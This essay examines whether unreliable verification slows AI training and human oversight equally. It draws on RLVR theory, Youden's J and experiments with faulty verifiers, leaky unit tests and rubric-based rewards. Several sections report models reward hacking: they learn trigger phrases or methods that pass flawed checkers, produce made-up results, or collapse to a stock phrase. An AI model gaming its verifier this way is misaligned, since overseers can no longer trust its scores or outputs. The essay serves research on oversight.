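# Does a lack of reliable verification slow AI capabilities and human oversight equally?

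## The question, and the two jobs a verifier does

Suppose an AI system writes a program that sorts customer records, and the program comes with a full suite of unit tests. These short scripts run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers, so anyone can find out in seconds whether it works without reading its code. If the system writes a memo recommending which research projects a company should fund over the next three years, nobody can check it this way. According to *Benchmarking real work*, an essay on testing AI agents, strategy documents and exploratory research are poorly suited to automatic scoring and hard for people to judge. Two experienced directors may disagree about the memo, and the events that would show who was right are years away.

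A verifier is any procedure that scores an output as good or bad, such as a test suite, an answer key, a proof checker, a second AI model acting as judge, or a person who reads the work and gives a verdict. Verifiers do two jobs. In training, a verifier supplies the reward, the score from which the system learns. Once the work exists, a verifier lets a person decide whether to rely on it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives both as reasons why evaluation matters so much to automation. He writes that developers can train directly on the evaluation signal, and that people can automate a task in a way they trust much more easily when they can tell whether a system does it as they want.

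Some domains have no verifier that is both reliable and practical to use. This verification gap hampers both jobs, training and oversight. Oversight here means people judging AI outputs well enough to accept, reject or correct them. The open question is whether the gap hampers both equally. If it does, AI systems would stay mediocre at work people cannot check, which would limit the problem. If not, they could keep improving at that work long after people had lost the ability to tell good outputs from bad.

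(The generation–verification gap is something else, despite the name. It is the difference between how well a system can produce good answers and how well it can recognise them.)

### Training on a verifier's scores

The clearest example of a verifier in training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the training recipe for the model Tülu 3 introduced the term, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, made the method popular. RLVR runs in a loop of four steps.

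1. Sample. The model receives a task, say to write a function that finds the median of a list, and produces several answers. Suppose it produces eight.
2. Score. The verifier checks each answer. Here it runs the unit tests and gives one point for a pass and nothing for a failure.
3. Compare. The training procedure sets each score against the average of the group. If three answers passed, those three stand above the average and the other five below it.
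4. Update. The procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters so that answers like the three become more likely and answers like the five less likely.

Then the loop starts again with another task. Comparing answers within a group is a fairly recent method. An older one used an extra neural network to estimate how well the model was likely to do, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how the comparison makes that network unnecessary. But if all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, no answer stands out and the model learns nothing from the task. So even with a good verifier, the model has to succeed some of the time to learn.

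Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to provide the reward, whereas the earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, used a model of what people prefer. With a program providing the reward, training can run without anybody reading the answers. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, training then amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including bad outputs that it passes by mistake.

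### Relying on finished work

At least in mathematics, people can also decide whether to trust a finished output without reading it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. There was no paper for people to read, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, in a statement that appears in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

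So mathematicians can rely on a proof that they do not yet understand. Lean certifies that the code proves a formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians mean it. That is much less work than checking 17 million lines. The director has no similarly short way to check the research memo.

### Verifier's law

AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the fact that many tasks take far less effort to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about the same effort either way, and a few take much more effort to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

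From this Wei draws what he calls verifier's law. The ease of training an AI to solve a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. More exactly, the ease of training depends on five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- it is possible to check many solutions at the same time;
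- the score follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise;
- it is easy to rank different solutions to the same problem.

The sorting program does well on nearly all of these. A pass-or-fail test does not rank answers by itself, but Wei notes that averaging over many examples can give a graded score. The memo does badly on agreement, speed and noise. It may do somewhat better on ranking, since directors who cannot say whether a memo is right can sometimes agree that it is better than another.

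Wei's explanation for the law is that a model learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly argued that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh each time, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. People can make some tasks easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases let a quick test replace tedious code review. Today's verification gaps may therefore close with enough work, although it is hard to imagine an answer key for a three-year research strategy.

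This claim is not well enough established to be called a law. Nobody has measured the proportion, and Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to verify. Wei also remarks that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. That weakens the evidence considerably, because popular benchmarks then include very few of the tasks on which the law predicts slow progress.

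The law is also only about training. Training needs solutions to be checked in seconds, and many at once, because a run has to score an enormous number of them. A director reviewing one memo needs one verdict and can spend a week reaching it. Wei makes no claim about how good that verdict will be. A single verifier sometimes serves both purposes, though it would be a mistake to assume that one always will. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses refined guess-and-check, can look for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, and people can judge the result by the same measurement that steers the search.

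### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Some tasks are easier to judge reliably than others. In 2024, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike described tasks as ranging from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on that distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

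Fuzziness alone need not be much of an obstacle. Hardly anyone could write down the rules they use to recognise a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses very well, so their judgements make a good training signal. The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example from the history of science is the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted despite the lack of evidence for it. An AI trained on the approval of the leading physicists of 1880 would presumably have learned to write papers that treated the aether as real.

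Averaging the answers of more judges brings the verdict closer to the truth if their errors are random, but if their errors are systematic, it only adds confidence to a wrong answer. Experiment eventually helped correct physicists' shared belief in the aether, which they abandoned after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much AI safety research is hard to supervise and that researchers cannot count on that kind of correction.

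These labels fit individual tasks better than whole fields. Even a job that looks crisp, such as coding an experiment, involves judgement about what to measure and how to present the results. The funding memo is certainly fuzzy, but whether it is also hard to supervise depends on whether directors tend to err in the same direction, which is difficult to learn from the directors themselves.

### The symmetry claim and its rival

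The symmetry claim holds that a verification gap slows capability gains and human oversight to the same degree. Carlsmith comes closest to stating it when asking whether AI could take over research on AI safety. People evaluating such research will have to deal with systems that flatter their judges or engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the verifier instead of doing the task as intended. Carlsmith observes that the same problems affect research on making AI more capable, so they can slow that research too. They also hinder much profitable automation, which gives companies a strong reason to solve them. Carlsmith calls this a "source of comfort".

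Carlsmith qualifies this comfort by adding that mistakes in other fields may do less harm, that the solutions may arrive too late to help, and that some safety research may be unusually difficult to evaluate. "Can slow that down too" is also much weaker than "to the same degree", so the full symmetry claim goes beyond what Carlsmith defends.

On the rival view, AI systems can keep improving where people can no longer check their work. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, worried that AI progress brings harder and harder tasks within reach, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, develop a similar idea in an economic model that gives every task two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result depends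 on scarce human experience and on how long it takes to find out whether the result is good, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Because the cost of automation falls faster, more and more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, a region Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

The model is useful for stating the rival view precisely, but it does little to support it. Its conclusion follows largely from the assumption that human time limits verification and does not limit automation in the same way. Someone who thinks a lack of reliable verification slows capabilities and oversight equally would dispute that assumption. If training on a task also requires a good judgment of each attempt, a task that takes a lot of human time to verify should also take a lot of human time to automate.

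One reply is that training can use outcomes instead of a verifier's judgments. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, observes that research ideas are hard to judge on their own, but that a good idea for improving AI eventually raises benchmark scores. A developer could reward higher scores without judging the idea. Such rewards may be rare and slow to arrive, though Griffin thinks this particular difficulty affects capability and safety research more evenly.

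### What "equally" could mean

People who argue about symmetry may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean an equal loss of speed. Suppose that systems improve at writing memos only a fifth as fast as they improve at writing programs, and that a reviewer can check only a fifth as many memos as programs in a day. The lack of reliable verification has then slowed both activities by the same factor. But it is not clear what this comparison means, because one figure is a rate of improvement and the other is a rate of work. Griffin makes the related point that there is no objective way to compare progress in different research fields, and that what matters is whether the safety problem for a given level of capability is solved before that capability arrives.

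They may instead mean that training stops improving a system at about the level of difficulty where people can no longer judge its work. The hope that the problem limits itself depends on this reading. With a shared limit, people could still check systems' work however quickly the systems reached it, whereas slowing both equally might only delay the point at which people can no longer keep up.

Or they may mean that the gap affects the same tasks, so that training lacks a usable signal on exactly the tasks whose results people cannot judge. What Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk Zone would then be empty. One complication is that a model can improve at tasks it wasn't trained on. If practice at writing programs also makes a model better at writing memos, then memos count among the tasks where AI is improving, even though no verifier ever scored one.

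### What evidence would count

Testing whether the two slow equally requires two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers spoil a verifier by a known amount and measure how much more slowly a model learns. In the other, they take a checking tool away from human reviewers and measure how much worse the reviewers do. For the second kind, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes testing the same people with and without an automated checker, on new cases that include planted errors, and counting false alarms as well as misses. It measures how well somebody can tell flawed work from sound work with a score called d′ ("d-prime"). In a worked example, d′ is 2.993 with the checker and 1.645 without it, so an organisation that tested its staff only with the checker would badly overestimate what they could do alone.

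Plotting the true quality of a system's work and the accuracy of the people judging it, over tasks of increasing difficulty, would help show whether capabilities and oversight stop at the same point. If they do, quality should level off around where accuracy collapses, whereas on the rival view quality should keep climbing.

The difficulty is that somebody has to know the true quality of work that people supposedly cannot judge, and researchers have proposed a few ways around this. Leike recommends planting a subtle flaw in a real answer and randomly showing evaluators either the original or the flawed version. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, with the experts' verdict treated as the truth and the non-experts acting as overseers. They also suggest research problems whose solutions appeared after the system's training data ends. All of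 these are substitutes for the case that matters most, in which no expert knows the answer either.

Whether the gap affects the same tasks depends partly on how far skills carry over from checkable work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

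A low score on one date is compatible with both views, even though it seems to favour symmetry. The test is whether performance on judgement tasks stays low as training on checkable tasks expands, as the symmetry claim implies, or rises, as the rival view implies. A rise would be weak evidence if the scores came from the same judge that supplied the training reward, since the model might only have learned to produce answers that judge scores highly.

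## How errors in a verifier change what training teaches

Researchers have often added a known amount of error to a verifier to study the effect on training. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, the kind of error mattered more than the number of errors. Random errors mostly delay learning. But if a model can learn to trigger the verifier's mistakes, it may stop improving early or lose the ability it started with. This matters to whether capabilities and oversight slow equally, because a developer can make up for a delay with more computing power, but longer training does not reliably help a model that has stopped improving.

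### Two error rates and J

A verifier that only accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways. It can accept a bad output, which is a false positive, or reject a good one, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Youden's index, written J, combines them:

J = (share of good outputs accepted) − (share of bad outputs accepted)

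A verifier's J is 1 minus the sum of its false positive and false negative rates. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that decides by coin toss has a J of 0, and so does one that accepts everything. If J is below 0, bad outputs are more likely to pass than good ones.

If verifiers A and B each accept 90% of good outputs, but A accepts 10% of bad outputs and B accepts 50%, then A's J is 0.8 and B's is 0.4. These values are realistic. Gupta and Joshi tested two verifiers on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. A checker that compared answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

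### Why J sets the direction of learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how such errors affect the loop of sampling, scoring, comparing and updating. It takes a single question, sorts the model's possible answers into good and bad, and tracks p, the probability that the model gives a bad one.

1. Score. A good answer earns a point whenever the verifier accepts it, so its average score is the share of good answers that the verifier accepts. The average score of a bad answer is the share of bad answers that the verifier accepts. The difference between these averages is J.
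2. Compare. The training procedure subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by σ, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Subtracting leaves the gap between good and bad answers unchanged, and dividing turns it into J/σ.
3. Update. Write the model's leaning towards bad answers as log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). An update then changes z by −η · p(1 − p) · J/σ on average, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when good and bad answers are equally common. It vanishes when the model gives only one kind, since there is then nothing to compare.
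4. Convert. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the same factor comes in again.

Putting these together gives the equation of motion, in which t counts training steps:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

As long as the model gives some good and some bad answers, everything on the right of the equation apart from J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J alone determines which way p moves. If J is above zero, bad answers become rarer and accuracy rises towards 100%. If J is zero, p only drifts at random, depending on which answers the model samples. If J is below zero, bad answers become more common until the model gives almost nothing else.

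The equation also gives the speed. Once bad answers are rare, (1 − p)² is close to 1. If the verifier rejects some good answers, σ also settles at a constant, σ₀, and the solution becomes simple:

p ≈ σ₀ / (η · J · t)

Doubling the steps then halves the share of bad answers that remain. If the verifier never rejects a good answer, σ shrinks as the scores become more uniform, and doubling the steps divides that share by four.

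### Training with verifiers A and B

A and B reject the same share of good answers, so σ₀ is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for both. By the late-time formula, the share of bad answers is 0.375/(ηt) with A and 0.75/(ηt) with B, so it falls to 1% when ηt reaches 37.5 with A and 75 with B. In what Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate", training with B takes twice as many steps at the same learning rate, but the model ends up just as accurate.

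The factor of two applies only late in training. When nine answers in ten are bad, the full equation predicts that learning will be about 2.6 times slower with B than with A, because the many bad answers that B accepts widen the spread of the scores. B's disadvantage is therefore greatest on the questions that the model finds hardest. A developer can make up for this by running more training steps, but someone deciding whether to rely on one finished answer can't.

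These results assume, among other things, that the model sometimes succeeds, because p can never fall from exactly 1. Even then, progress can be extremely slow. With verifier A, p in the equation falls about 400 times more slowly when one answer in a hundred is good than when half are. A model's failure to improve at a hard task is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a verification gap.

Another assumption is that nothing limits how far training moves the model from its original behaviour. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages large moves. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles at a level where the penalty balances the reward. The lower J is, the closer that level is to the starting point. With such a penalty, B would leave the model less accurate than A would, no matter how long training went on.

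The verifier's error rates may also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without an answer key and correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models, but only 17% from strong ones. If it accepted 90% of correct answers from both groups, its J would be 0.58 for the weak models and 0.07 for the strong ones. The measurement comes from a fixed set of models, not a training run, so it only suggests how J might change as a model improves.

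### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using about 10,000 Python problems. They ran the unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
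|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy moved in the direction the equation predicts. It rose when J was above zero, barely changed when J was zero, and fell to almost nothing when J was −0.1. The claim about the end point is much less secure, because the runs stopped while the noisier settings were still well behind. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about where the curves would have ended.

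In the two settings with a J of 0.3, the verifier that rejects 70% of good answers did better than the one that accepts 70% of bad answers but never rejects a good one. This fits the full equation, which predicts that learning at the starting accuracy is more than twice as fast with the stricter verifier. Few answers pass that verifier, but every one that does is right. The late-time formulas predict the opposite ranking, but they don't apply to these runs, which ended while most answers were still bad. The result suggests that on hard tasks, accepting bad work hurts training more than rejecting good work does.

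In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on 40% of them, so that wrong answers earned the point and right answers earned nothing. This lowered J to 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards on 50% of the problems, which makes J zero, training failed.

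This tolerance for bad rewards may not carry over to tasks where the model has to learn something new, so it doesn't show that training hardly needs a verifier. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases typical of careful reasoning and never checked its answers. It still reached 70.2% before its outputs grew too long for it to finish. Most of the climb to 75.9% evidently did not depend on knowing which answers were right. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason from its original training text, and that the rewards mainly brought this out.

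Experiments on code found similar results at lower error rates. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports training runs with Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Reversing the test results for a whole group of answers lowered the score by less than one percentage point at error rates up to 20%, and by about two points at 30%. From 40%, the loss was substantial. However, the test set had only 90 exercises, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of nearly three points.

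In the MBPP runs, flipping the rewards of single answers lowered the best score more than flipping the rewards of whole groups, where a group is all the answers to one question. Lv and colleagues had expected single-answer flips to matter even less than group flips. With 10% of rewards flipped, the best score was 0.864 for single answers and 0.891 for whole groups, against 0.900 with correct rewards, although only two runs tested the single-answer setting. Flipping a whole group reverses every comparison between its answers. Since nine groups in ten stay intact, the reversals cancel only some of the learning, and training still pushes the model in the right direction, at 80% of the strength. Flipping one answer changes how the answers in a group compare with each other, so a model can learn quite different things from two verifiers with the same error rates.

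### Runs that do not fit the equation

When Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards for Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to zero, even though it is about the same size as the Qwen model that coped with 40% reversed rewards. J was 0.4 in that run, the same as for verifier B, so Llama should only have learned more slowly. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama's weaker reasoning, which may be right, but J contains no information about the model.

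Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. These losses are easier to reconcile with the theory because the runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, and under those conditions a lower J means a lower final accuracy. The runs also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far a single update can change the model. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

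But a model can improve even when its rewards are random. According to Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, so J was zero, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

Researchers disagree about why. Clipping may amplify habits that the model already had, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. The model may also have seen the test problems before, which is known as contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. Contamination would also cast some doubt on the 72.0% that Lv and colleagues found, since they used the same benchmark and a model from the same family. The problem is widespread, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies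 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Errors a model can learn to produce

A model cannot learn to exploit random errors in a verifier. But real verifiers tend to make the same mistake whenever an output has a certain feature, and a model can learn to produce that feature. This concern predates RLVR. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimisation of learned reward models, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall.

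In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of verifier errors using simple arithmetic. Their models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so a program could always tell whether an answer was right. The researchers deliberately added different faults to the verifier and trained a separate model with each one. They tested Qwen3-1.7B on 500 new problems.

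- With an exact verifier, it got 85.6% right.
- With random errors, it got between 82.2% and 85.3%, even when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers.
- With a verifier that also accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one, it got 69.2%.
- With a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a certain harmless stock word, it got 64.3%.
- With a different word as the trigger, it got 0.6%.

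The same pattern appeared in OLMo3-7B and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

The plateau, at 64% or 69%, occurs because more of the model's wrong answers pass as it learns the trick. The false-positive rate climbs towards 100% and J falls towards zero. Soon almost every answer in a group earns the point, and learning stops. Training doesn't push the model to lose what it has already learned, because its correct answers pass as well.

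When the verifier rewarded the word, the model learned the method that came with it instead of simply inserting the word into otherwise sound answers. The model made up its results when it used that method, which caused the collapse to 0.6%.

To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as how far outputs containing the trigger would score, on average, above or below their group's average under a perfect verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word trigger phrases, and four of the phrases showed the pattern.

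| Outputs containing the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase associated with bad answers caused a collapse, while a rare one did no harm because the model stopped using it before it could spread. Phrases associated with good answers led to plateaus, whether they were common or fairly rare.

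The phrase in the top row is a serious problem for J as a measure of a verifier. The models began with about 20% of their answers right, so the phrase could have appeared in at most about 16% of the wrong ones. J therefore started at about 0.84 or higher, which is better than verifier A. This verifier accepted every correct answer, so J could never have fallen below zero. According to the equation, accuracy should have risen or stayed the same, but it fell to 0.02.

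The equation goes wrong because it treats all bad answers alike, when one kind passed every time and the others never did. In a fuller version of the model by Rad and colleagues, when there are several kinds of good answer, training concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. If a wrong kind that always passes behaves the same way, it could displace the right ones. This is only a guess, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet produced a theory of exploitable errors for this sort of training.

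A verifier with a lower overall error rate can even produce worse models. Egashira and colleagues tightened the verifier that accepted nearly correct answers so that it allowed errors on only one side of the true value. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, probably because it steadily pushed them towards overestimating or underestimating.

False negatives did far less damage in these experiments. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and, after a delay, improved much as usual. A model can get around false negatives and still do the task properly, whereas false positives let it avoid the task. But if the verifier rejects every answer in some domain, the model gets no training signal there.

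Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the model and on how consistently the error occurs. The word behind the 0.6% result had no effect on a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, because that model never used the word during training. The danger therefore can't be judged from the verifier alone, and a test on one model may give false comfort about the next. When the word triggered the verifier's error only half the time, the models did not take it up, and they learned almost as well as with an exact verifier. The survey also found exploitable faults in judge models used as verifiers, and in one such run 94% of a model's outputs became a single stock phrase.

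### Leaky tests in ordinary use

These triggers were artificial, so they may not show what the faults of an ordinary verifier do. Zhang (2026) ran the most careful test of ordinary faults in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, choosing the main analysis in advance. MBPP comes with about three unit tests per exercise, which let some wrong programs through. Another project has written about a hundred more tests for each exercise. Zhang trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on the same 250 exercises with either the original tests or the stricter extra ones, doing five runs of 400 steps with each set.

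The leaky tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward during training than the strict tests. On 292 exercises not used in training, scored by the extra tests, the models trained with the strict tests finished only 0.2 points ahead, and the statistical upper limit on their lead was 0.75 points. Zhang had decided beforehand to count any lead under 1.5 points as acceptable.

So the leak inflated the score without much harm to the skill. But the comparison has little room to show harm, because both versions improved by only about two to three points on the held-out MBPP exercises and by less on a second benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average gain.

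Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the leaky tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests or similar causes. The leaky tests therefore did reward wrong programs, but the model did not learn to exploit this. The share of reward that went to such programs was about the same at the end of training as at the start, and it did not grow in an 800-step follow-up with two other small models. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. In the exercise that leaked most, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick.

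This partly supports the equation, because J was above zero and wrong programs did not take over. But they persisted, except perhaps in one of the three model families, where their share declined. One reason is that a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a right one, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. On the leakiest exercises, the groups seldom contained a right program.

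Zhang's models were very small and the exercises were short. Larger models might find exploits that these could not, and the study does not rule this out.

Mistakes in an answer key affect training differently. Earlier researchers reported that training on "100% incorrect" answers reduced performance by only about 5%. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) explains that this was misleading because many of the supposedly wrong answers were right. When the answers really were wrong, the loss was more than 9%, and improved training algorithms did not prevent it. Gupta and Joshi, who describe the same research in more detail, report that the wrong keys were the model's own mistakes. The average loss over five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points when all were wrong. Each time the question comes up, such a key rewards the mistake the model was already inclined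 to make.

### Occasional exact checks

Egashira and colleagues also used the exact verifier for some training steps and a faulty one for the rest. When the faulty verifier alone had caused a plateau, using the exact one for one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. The same proportion only slowed a collapse, and preventing the collapse required the exact verifier on every second step.

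The models usually still kept the trigger in their answers. They learned to combine it with correct work, so nearly every answer passed the faulty verifier and only the exact one affected what they learned. Training can therefore work with far fewer good judgements than there are answers to score, at least when the faulty verifier does not reward a bad method. This is evidence against the symmetry claim in domains where exact checks are possible but expensive. It is much weaker evidence in the case of the three-year research memo, because no one can give an exact verdict on even one memo in ten.

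## Training on tasks that have no exact verifier

Developers who want a model to write better research memos cannot wait three years to score each attempt. They can reward the model using an approximate score, usually from another model, or train it on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, and hope the skill carries over. If either method works well, a verification gap slows training much less than the lack of an answer key suggests.

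Much of the recent work on approximate scores uses rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for a good answer, like the marking scheme for an exam. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, describes how rubrics break one overall verdict into smaller ones, which in the most detailed rubrics are yes-or-no questions. A judge can say whether the memo states its assumptions, whether its costs add up, and whether it considers what happens if a project fails, even though no judge can say today whether it backs the right projects. The hope is that memos that do well on such questions are usually better.

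### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards* on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. One medical question describes a 65 kg man whose blood has become dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the dataset's reference answer recommends about 150 to begin with.

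Before training starts, a language model reads the question and the reference answer and writes the criteria. GPT-4o did this for the medical questions and o3-mini for the science questions, with seven or eight criteria per question on average. The bicarbonate question has seven:

- two essential criteria: apply the right formula, and recommend about 150 milliequivalents;
- three important criteria: explain why the patient should get only part of the dose at first, show the calculation, and use the patient's own figures;
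- one optional criterion: explain what the patient's test result means;
- one pitfall: failing to mention the risk of correcting too fast.

During training, the model (Qwen2.5-7B) writes 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judges them. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning the criteria into a score. In the explicit method, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion separately, and the reward is

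r = (total weight of the criteria that the answer meets) / (total weight of all the criteria)

An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Training then proceeds exactly as in RLVR, which is the special case where the rubric has one criterion and a program can check it.

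Adding up weights can reward a dangerous answer, as the bicarbonate example shows. Suppose an answer uses the right formula, shows the calculation, uses the patient's figures, and then recommends giving all 780 milliequivalents at once. If the judge credits the first three, the answer earns 2.4 of the 5.3 available across the seven weights, a reward of 0.45, for a dose about five times too high. If one of the other 15 answers recommends the safe dose, it will probably score higher and training will favour it. If none does, training will favour whichever dangerous answer is best presented.

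### What the rubrics added

The starting model, the judge and the training algorithm were the same in every run, so only the reward differed. The simplest alternative to a rubric is to have the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 without criteria or a reference answer. The implicit rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this alternative on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, not percentage points. Its lead over training with a judge that had the reference answer but no rubric was much smaller.

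In a smaller set of runs, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others. These runs help separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A mark from 1 to 10, with no reference answer | 23.9% |
| A mark from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
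| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The third row matters most for the research memo, because nobody has a reference answer to a question about the next three years. Gunjal and colleagues stress how far its score falls below the fourth row's, but it is also far above the first row's, even though the judge had no more information about the right answer. Writing the criteria down was enough to make training with the same judge much more effective. The criteria did not have to come from a very capable model. Those written by a model with 7 billion parameters, the same size as the model being trained, led to a score of 31.9%.

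Small differences in these scores probably mean little. Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method significantly outperformed marking against a reference answer, but it led by 0.3 points. Removing labels such as "essential" and "important" from the criteria raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, which suggests either that weighting the criteria doesn't help or that a difference of a point or two is within the noise. Using one generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as "is concise", did clearly worse than writing a rubric for each question.

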